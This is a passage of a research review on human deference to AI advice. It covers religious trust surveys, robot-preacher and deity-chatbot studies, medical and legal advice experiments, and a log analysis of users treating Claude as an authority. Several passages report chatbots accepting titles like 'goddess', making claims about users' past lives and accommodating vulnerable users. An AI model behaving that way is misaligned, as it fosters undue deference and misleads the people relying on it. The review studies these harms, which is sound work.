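| Worry that AI will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | – | 72% | 63% |
| Often use AI in their personal lives | 31% | 44% | 16% |

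News reports give different figures for the worry about scripture because they describe different groups. For instance, Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports the figures for all adults and for pastors but not the 83% for practising Christians. It is less clear why Christianity Daily reported that 40% of millennials rated AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, while Barna's own page now gives 44%. Both figures support an estimate of about two in five.

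The gap between practising Christians and pastors on spiritual growth is far too large to be due to sampling error, but it has several possible causes. Pastors use AI less, so they may be less comfortable with it. They may also be better at spotting its mistakes, or dislike competing with it. The pastors were all Protestant, while the practising Christians came from a survey of the general public, so the figures don't compare pastors with their own congregations.

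The question about pastors is also ambiguous. People can agree that AI and pastors are equally trustworthy because they think both give excellent advice or because they think both are useless. Christianity Daily reports that 27% of non-Christians agreed, and some of them may just have a low opinion of pastors. A separate question about trust in pastors would have distinguished the two groups.

Fewer people have used AI for religious purposes than say they would trust it. Barna found that about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or asked it a Bible question in the past month. That third includes people who asked which book a verse comes from and people who asked whether to forgive a violent father. Barna also reports that roughly four in ten said AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, but help with Bible study need not involve deference.

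The stated margins of error, 2.0 points for adults and 2.8 for pastors, look too small. The usual 95% formula gives about 2.5 and 4.7 points for samples of these sizes, and a larger margin for practising Christians, who are only part of the adult sample. Religion Unplugged notes that Gloo, Barna's partner in the research, also sells AI products to churches, and that Barna says its findings are independent of its sponsors.

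### Do religious people ask AI for moral advice more often?

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, tested the common assumption that religious people would be the most reluctant to ask a machine moral questions. They ran two preregistered surveys of Americans, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September, and balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, prayed and attended services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

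People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. People's ratings of their own religiousness correlated less strongly with asking, at 0.21 and 0.27. Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

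Zheng and colleagues then looked for mediators, factors that might explain the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot. In the first survey, each extra point of religious practice was associated with 0.256 more points of seeking moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, such as friends and family. Each extra point of that general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 more points of asking AI. Multiplying the two slopes gives 0.226, the part of the total link of about 0.32 that general advice-seeking might explain.

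| Possible route from religious practice to asking AI | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice from many other sources | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Seeing AI chatbots as moral authorities | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Seeing AI chatbots as humanlike | not tested | 0.010 |
| Respect for authority in general | not tested | −0.006 |
| Left over | 0.026 | 0.106 |

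Only the first two routes were statistically significant. Several other candidates had already dropped out, including intellectual humility, fear of being judged, self-reflection and the belief that morality is objective. Religious participants scored much higher on respect for authority, but it explained nothing once the other factors were in the model. This counts against the theory that religious people consult chatbots because they are used to obeying.

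The evidence for the route through AI's moral authority is weaker than the table suggests. In the second survey, religious practice no longer predicted seeing AI as a moral authority once the researchers adjusted for demographics, and the mediation figures appear to come from models without that adjustment. The main route has a different weakness, because its mediator and outcome are nearly the same question. The mediator measures how often people seek moral advice from 13 sources, and the outcome measures how often they seek it from a fourteenth, so anyone who tends to tick high numbers will score high on both.

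Even a solid mediation result wouldn't establish causation, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. Perhaps religious life teaches people to ask for advice, and they go on to ask chatbots too. But people who like asking for advice may be drawn to religion, or an event such as a divorce may lead someone to seek help from a church, family and ChatGPT. Using a chatbot every day might also lead someone to see it as an authority. Model fit can't distinguish between these explanations, because both models were saturated, meaning that they had enough free parameters to fit the observed correlations perfectly. A model with the arrows reversed could fit just as well. Researchers would need to follow people over time or change one factor experimentally.

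Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show causation, and they don't claim that people who seek a chatbot's moral advice follow it. Their finding also doesn't mean that religious people like AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) links higher religiosity to negative attitudes towards AI, including among 411 religious Americans asked whether they saw it as a threat. Many of Barna's respondents evidently both use AI and worry about it, so an assessor can't infer one from the other.

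### Robot preachers and reminders of God

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, measured behaviour, starting at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. Mindar is built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each (about $8) to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human preacher. However, visitors had chosen which preacher to hear, and Mindar's audience was less likely to believe in God to begin with (39% against 62%). The difference in donations persisted after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations.

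Their second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, removed most of that problem. A robot gave the sermon on some days and a human on others, in random order, using the same words from the *Tao Te Ching*. Based on the published model, the 239 participating visitors gave about 27% less after the robot's sermon. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and slightly less inclined to pass on the message. But the researchers randomised days, not people, over only two weeks, and their analysis treated every visitor as an independent case. A few busy or generous days could therefore have affected the result more than the statistics imply.

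In the third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Some were told that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. They rated the AI author's credibility at 4.4 out of 10 and the human's at 7.6. When asked to imagine hearing the sermon in their own church, those who thought an AI had written it also reported less religious commitment (5.4 against 6.4).

Jackson and colleagues explain this by arguing that believers learn from people who visibly make sacrifices for their faith, such as celibate monks, and that a robot can't give up anything. If that is right, the result may not carry over to the deity chatbot, since worshippers don't expect a god to prove its sincerity through sacrifice. Mindar looks like a deity, but the studies compared machines with humans, so they can't show whether that appearance helped or hurt. Donations are also an incomplete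 measure, since a visitor who gives nothing may still take the sermon seriously.

The three studies support one another, and in *Scientific American* the researchers describe the second and third as replications of the first. No other team appears to have repeated them. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes a related experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction. This result agrees with the temple studies, but the participants got no guidance from an AI.

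A better-known finding on religion and AI did not replicate. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to accept AI recommendations. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the effect appeared across eight experiments. The paper also used data on robo-advisers (programs that manage investments) from 53,563 people in 21 countries.

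In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely replicated the five online experiments and found no effect. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists the attempt as failed and quotes correlations of 0.03 or less. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) pointed to how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either might matter, but they proposed these explanations after the replication failed, so the explanations need their own test. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and the international data are correlational. For now, an assessor shouldn't assume that putting users in a religious frame of mind makes them more likely to follow AI advice.

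### Predictions about a person's own life

A deity chatbot might predict people's futures, as gods and oracles traditionally have. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave each of 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Participants rated the AI's predictions about as valid as the psychological ones, and the astrological ones about two-thirds of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

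Participants who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Those who rated the astrological predictions one point higher rated the AI's about 0.3 points higher, after adjustment for personality, education and other traits. People who believed in the paranormal also tended to believe the AI's predictions, and more analytical thinkers were not clearly less likely to do so. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". Some people give high ratings to everything, which would explain part of the pattern. The half of participants who received unfavourable predictions rated them more than a point less valid than the other half rated favourable ones, whatever the source.

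*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed with 1,305 participants that believing an AI can predict their choices can also cost people money. The study used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has already predicted your choice, and Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted that you would take Box B alone. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays $1 more. But if you think the AI can foresee your choice, you may feel that you will get the $3 only if you give up the $1.

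In the second study, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B and left the $1 behind when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. There was no real prediction, and nobody had told participants how accurate the AI was. In a five-round version, the system always predicted that people would take both boxes. By the last round, 31% still took only Box B, which paid them nothing.

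Some philosophers defend taking only Box B, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake. But by their reasoning, it has the higher expected value only if the prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time. With accuracy *p*, the expected value is 3*p* dollars for taking only Box B and 4 − 3*p* dollars for taking both, and these are equal when *p* is 2/3. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Many who took only Box B therefore seem to have given up the dollar without believing the AI was accurate enough to justify doing so.

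The AI made no recommendations in these experiments, so they don't measure deference to advice. They do suggest that assessors should record a chatbot's predictions as well as its recommendations. If the deity chatbot tells a widow that she will sell the house by spring, she may start acting as though the sale were settled. Predictions from human experts also had this effect. In hypothetical scenarios such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, compared with 27% for an AI and 11% with no prediction. Naito and Shirado did not test a religious predictor.

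### Evidence beyond American Christians

Evidence from India on chatbots that speak as gods is mostly journalism. Coutinho (2026), in *OMG! AI’ve Got A Godly Advice*, reports on apps that give advice as Krishna, Hanuman or Jesus, and the article's summary describes people turning to them "blindly" in a crisis. Nobody seems to have published an Indian survey of how common this deference is.

Muslims seeking religious guidance can choose from a wide range of chatbots. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a state-backed chatbot from the UAE's Fatwa Council that answers common questions from a fixed body of approved texts, and independent ones such as SheikhGPT that give answers resembling a fatwa, a scholar's ruling on Islamic law. Some users prefer a general chatbot. In Hyphen's *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025),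 Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, said he would usually ask ChatGPT because he did not want to "pester a shaikh or an imam". He chose it for convenience, which does not imply that he thinks it has more authority than an imam.

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) tests six AI systems on 50 questions about the Quran, Islamic law and personal problems. It evaluates the answers but doesn't measure what users do with them. An assessor could measure over-reliance directly by showing Muslim users some of the answers that scholars judge to be wrong and counting how many users accept them.

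Online discussions are another source of evidence, but a poor one for estimating how common a belief or practice is. Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums and used a language model to extract the religious or spiritual points. They found people comparing AI to a god, a prophet or the Antichrist, and some who claimed that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT. But they had searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. Five of the six forums were about technology or philosophy, and much of the discussion concerned what AI might become. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), who also studied Reddit in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, warn that people who post there may not be typical of AI users.

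### Testing the deity chatbot

No published experiment appears to have randomly given an AI system a spiritual label and then measured what people did with its advice. The temple studies measured behaviour but compared a robot with a human. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier study in 24 countries that varied a spiritual label on human speakers. People found obscure New Age statements more believable from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. A god's name might therefore make a chatbot less persuasive to some people, but this would need to be tested directly.

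Such a test could recruit people who already worship the god in question and give each of them $20. Participants would first decide how much to donate to a hospice and how much to keep. A chatbot would then recommend, at random, giving either $4 more or $4 less, and they would make a final decision with the real money. Because the recommendation is a number, the assessor can calculate each person's weight on advice. Participants whose first choice is less than $4 from $0 or $20 can only get advice in one direction, so their results need to be analyzed separately.

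The same model would give the same reasons to four groups. The first group would see them presented by a plain AI assistant, and the second by an AI guide to a god's scripture. The third would see the god's name and picture above the same words. The fourth would also see the name and picture, but the text would be in the god's first-person voice ("I ask you to give").

In an invented example, the average weights are 0.20 for the assistant, 0.22 for the guide, 0.30 for the god's name, and 0.42 for the name and voice together. Compared with the assistant, the scripture label would add only 0.02 and the name 0.10, while the voice would add another 0.12 on top of the name. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.4, the test needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10.

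Experiments that present a chatbot as a god need to test both advice to give more and advice to keep more. The god's name may remind people of their duty to be generous, which would lead them to give more whatever the chatbot recommended. If they were deferring to the chatbot, they would give less when it told them to keep more.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives a good reason to recruit human participants rather than save money by simulating them with language models. Models given the profiles of real participants reproduced those people's initial confidence in religious and scientific claims, but not their reactions when an expert admitted that something was a mystery, and an experiment on deference depends on reactions of that kind.

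The first round should exclude recently bereaved people, even though they are the app's market, and all participants should be told afterwards that the same model wrote all the advice. If this round shows a large effect, the maker could randomise the label for new customers who consent and track small, reversible actions, such as whether a widow phones the friend the chatbot suggested calling. The maker should not experiment on more important choices, such as her decision about the house.

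## Measuring deference to expert advice

Many medical and legal questions have right answers, so an assessor can count how often people follow an expert system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. This is rarely possible with moral or spiritual advice.

### Counting correct and incorrect advice separately

Suppose an assessor is comparing two versions of the doctor app. Participants read descriptions of symptoms, get the app's advice and choose whether to see a doctor today or wait. They make 1,000 decisions with each version. A panel of doctors has agreed on the right choice in every case, and the assessor has set up each version to give the right advice in 900 cases and the wrong advice in 100. All the numbers are invented.

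| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 900) | 855 (95%) | 846 (94%) |
| Incorrect advice followed (of 100) | 80 (80%) | 25 (25%) |
| All advice followed (of 1,000) | 935 (93.5%) | 871 (87.1%) |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 875 | 921 |

Version B's users followed less of the advice than Version A's and made better decisions, even though Version A seems to have earned more trust. Version A's users followed 93.5% of the advice, which looks sensible when the app is right 90% of the time, but this overall figure doesn't show that they followed 80 of the 100 wrong answers.

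As with moral advice, users' own ratings might not reveal the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relationship between trust and reliance isn't linear.

Some of version A's users would have made the same mistakes without the app. To find out how many, the assessor could give the same 100 cases to people who don't have the app. If they choose wrongly in 35 cases, the app accounts for about 45 of the 80 mistakes. The assessor should also count wrong advice to wait separately from wrong advice to see a doctor, because waiting with a heart attack can be fatal, while an unnecessary appointment takes an afternoon.

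### Two views of how people treat algorithms

Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether people trust machines too little or too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which they called "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats aversion and appreciation as errors that people make in different circumstances. That seems right, and one important circumstance is whether people have seen the algorithm fail.

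### How often people follow wrong answers

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser has a good or bad record. Participants answered 30 hard questions about science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

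When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right adviser 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, though Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People started out trusting the adviser and stopped only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

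Users of the doctor app will rarely get such evidence. Most headaches go away, so someone told that her headache is harmless will usually feel the app was right, even if it missed a warning sign. But the experiments may exaggerate the problem for easier questions. In a trial run, students got only 47% of the experiments' questions right, which is no better than guessing, so participants often had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

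Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, counted correct and incorrect advice separately, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first study, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

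| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | 54.4% | 52.8% | – |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | 92.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Answered correctly | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

People who consulted the assistant followed about four in five of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But some of these people would have given the same wrong answers without the assistant, since people working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% with the faulty assistant is a better measure of the harm. If the assistant affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528), so roughly one in four consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one.

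Average accuracy also hides this harm. The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without it. They were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%).

In a later online study of 450 people, one group earned a bonus for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that got neither bonuses nor feedback. Because the same group got both, the study can't show which one helped, but the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback was at least part of the reason.

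Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave as arguing that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiment, in which people answered seven trick questions with a chatbot available, can't establish that. It also can't show how much of the chatbot's effect was deference, because the wrong answers came with explanations and no group got the same answers from a source with no authority.

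Most of Shaw and Nave's participants lost nothing by being wrong. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an interactive experiment, not specific to any profession, in which participants had money at stake. They tended to follow AI advice even when it contradicted the information they had or their own judgement, often at a cost to themselves and to third parties. This is stronger evidence of deference than a wrong answer to a puzzle, because these participants had reasons to choose differently and set them aside. The effect on third parties also matters for the doctor app, since many of its users will be parents asking about a child.

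### Ratings of medical and legal answers

Studies of medical and legal advice have often measured what people think of an answer rather than what they do with it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four doctors judged the AI's answers, and the researchers used their verdicts to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

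Next, 96 people without medical expertise each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers to be valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice. The averages were 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

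The title's claim that people "over trust" AI answers is stronger than these results support. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one doctor said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe", so a low-accuracy answer wasn't necessarily wrong. The human answers were also a weak comparison because they were quick posts on a website, some full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's.

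A newer study, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), supports the more basic finding that people can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. It tested labels that show a chatbot's sources or confidence. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect answers 3.63.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared legal advice from GPT-4o and British lawyers. They used 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, and asked members of the public to rate from 1 to 9 how confident they would be acting on each answer. People who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o's answers 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a similar preference (7.08 against 6.82). But when people knew who had written each answer, the ratings did not differ significantly (7.42 against 7.30).

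Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, so they measured preference rather than over-reliance. In one of their published examples, a homeowner says the council has refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. GPT-4o's advice is to comply with the council to avoid fines. The lawyer explains that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, such as those for conservation areas. Most readers would have no way of knowing which answer to believe, but if the lawyer is right and no special rules apply, a homeowner who follows GPT-4o's advice will give up a fence she is entitled to build.

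### Does an expert title make a difference?

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether the same AI system was given an expert title and then measured how much of its wrong advice people followed, though two of the studies above come close.

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had really written them. The label generally made little difference. People found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label had no clear effect on low-accuracy ones. This is weak evidence that the label adds trust only where the advice deserves it. There were only about 33 people per label, and the researchers looked at eight ratings for each of three kinds of answer, so one or two differences could easily have arisen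 by chance.

In the legal study, naming the source raised the average rating of the lawyers' advice by 0.56 points on a nine-point scale, and of GPT-4o's advice by 0.19. The word "lawyer" therefore added only about 0.4 points more than "LLM" did, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

Both studies used the title to refer to a human. Believing that a doctor wrote an answer is a good reason to trust it, but users of an AI that calls itself a doctor don't have that reason. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, instead varied how the chatbot itself spoke. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan the same health content in four styles: neutral, a description of what other health workers do, stories from fellow workers, and the formal voice of the health department.

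The workers liked the stories best, and often trusted the story-telling chatbot even when its advice was wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it made them pause and check the advice, so they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is evidence that signs of authority don't always increase over-reliance. It may not apply to the doctor app, because these workers regularly have to reconcile official rules with what families will accept, and a patient at home may respond very differently to a kindly doctor than the workers did to a government department.

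An assessor could test the effect of a title by giving three groups identically worded advice. The first would get it from a "health assistant", the second from an "AI doctor", and the third from an AI doctor with a name and a photograph in a white coat. Each participant would see several cases with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. If 70% of people follow the assistant's wrong advice and 80% follow the AI doctor's, the test needs about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The assessor should also compare how often each group follows the correct advice, because a title that makes people follow all advice more often hasn't helped them recognise good advice.

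### Rejecting good advice and leaving out facts

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, sometimes because it doesn't sound expert enough. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India conversations with two chatbots, Verity, which recommended rest, and Max, which prescribed medicine. Many participants thought that advice to rest amounted to doing nothing, and one said that Max "sounds more like a doctor". Only two said they preferred Verity because antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. The chatbots differed in both advice and manner, so the study can't show which difference persuaded people.

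*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of medical decisions described here, found that people often failed to benefit from the AI's medical information. The study gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. These included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is exhausted and constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

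When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and identified relevant conditions more often.

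Some of the loss happened because users left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about missing symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

Users also ignored correct suggestions. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of its conversations, and in at least three conversations out of ten, the user saw a relevant condition but left it off the final list. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described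 the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The results don't show how often people followed a wrong recommendation, which an assessor of the doctor app most needs to know. They do show that grading the app's answers to complete, well-written case descriptions isn't enough. Simulated patients aren't a substitute for real ones either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

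Following a chatbot can also lead people to reject a doctor's advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. These patients were less satisfied with their care and said they were less likely to comply with medical advice. This is a mistake only if the doctor's advice was better than the chatbot's, so an assessor should record what other advice users received and which of it they rejected.

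### What newer models change

Several of these studies used models that are now well out of date. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, while Schneiders and colleagues and Shaw and Nave both used GPT-4o. The Oxford-led trial collected its data between August and October 2024. Newer models have more medical and legal knowledge, and a model that prompted users for missing symptoms could fix part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Answering that would require repeating the trial with newer models.

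People's tendency to follow wrong answers may change less. Shaw and Nave, like Jones and colleagues, chose when the AI would be wrong, so their results depend mainly on how people respond to a confident mistake, not on how often a model makes one. As mistakes become rarer, users will also have fewer chances to learn when to be suspicious. Many newer models also display reasoning steps, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can encourage deference.

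Newer models differ widely in how they respond when users challenge their answers. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, sent 14 models scripted objections such as "You're not qualified to advise on this." After objections to health advice, the models shifted authority to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies, often by recommending a doctor. They did so in 49% of replies after objections to legal advice. Across all topics and question types, GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

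Neither figure shows whether the model was right to stand by its answer. If the doctor app almost never backs down, objecting won't expose its mistakes, and if it backs down often, a worried user could talk it out of good advice. An assessor should include conversations in which the user objects, and count how often the app abandons correct advice separately from how often it abandons incorrect advice.

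## Detecting deference in real conversations

Chat logs record the questions people actually ask chatbots, often about important decisions. But logs have no control group, so they can't show what a user would have done without the chatbot. They also rarely record what the user thought beforehand, what she values or what she did afterward. Researchers who study logs therefore look for words that suggest deference, and for later remarks that suggest it did harm.

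### How Anthropic searched its logs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Because they couldn't observe users' values, they mostly measured the potential for these harms.

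A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential harms, and four covered conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 also wrote descriptions of the behaviour. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster. No researcher read the conversations, and the phrases in the summaries are illustrations rather than exact quotations.

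To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on the same seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. That agreement is good enough for common categories but not for very rare ones. Opus rated roughly 380 of the 110,233 conversations, or about one in 290, as severe cases of treating the AI as an authority. If it wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 290, every severe case could be a mistake, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule that out.

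Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, show how much this can matter. They used a different model to search other chat logs for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. Two researchers then read all 133 messages the model flagged and confirmed only 82.

Screening can also miss cases. In a separate sample of 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings classed as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

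### Four levels of authority projection

Sharma and colleagues call it "authority projection" when a user places the AI above herself. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Sample phrase | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | "I've decided to go with option B instead" | More than 99% |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority in one field | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
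| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than herself | "you know better than me" | About 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

Oddly, the severe level is more common than the moderate one. One possible reason is that the rating instructions list titles such as "master" as signs of the severe level, so a conversation can be rated severe instead of moderate because of a habit of speech.

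If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 3,900 would mean about 26,000 severe cases every day. Sharma and colleagues assume the 100 million for illustration, and other chatbots may have very different rates.

The rating is based only on explicit statements, so it measures how much authority users say they give the AI, which can differ a lot from how much they defer to it. The model is told to ignore users who keep asking what to do, or who carry out every suggestion without question, unless they also say that the AI's judgement is better than theirs. A woman who follows all of Claude's advice without comment would be rated "none", while one who writes "you're always right" and then does as she pleases would be rated higher.

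Two of the harm scales come closer to measuring behaviour. One covers users who hand over moral judgements ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and the other covers users who hand over decisions and actions that involve their values. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations on the first scale and 1 in 6,000 on the second. Moderate cases of handing over decisions occurred in about 1 in 113, some 75 times the rate of moderate authority projection. People evidently ask Claude to decide things for them far more often than they say it has authority over them.

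### Divine titles and role play

In one cluster, users addressed Claude as "goddess", "Lord", "Archangel Michael" or "Prabhupada", the name of the Hare Krishna movement's founder. They accepted its claims about their chakras and soul missions without checking them. Some asked its permission to sleep, and some let it decide questions about marriage or their careers. In another cluster, Claude made pronouncements about users' past lives and divine identities, and often accepted titles such as "goddess". These users gave Claude an authority that Anthropic had not claimed for it.

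Other users gave Claude the authority of an expert. In one cluster, people asked Claude what they could eat, which medicines to take and whether to call 911, as if it were "a professional doctor". In conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser, and less often as a divine figure.

The second most common role came from a classification error, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. These users had put themselves above the AI, for example by making it call them "Master", and under the instructions such conversations should have scored "none".

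Some of the devotion was probably role play. Another of the divine titles was Nyarlathotep, a malevolent god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the summary of a cluster of "master" conversations mentions creative role play. The instructions for rating reality distortion exclude role play, but those for authority projection don't mention it.

Role play can make up a large part of a log. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots reply to vulnerable people, started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. The researchers removed very short transcripts and role play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145.

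### Signs of harm

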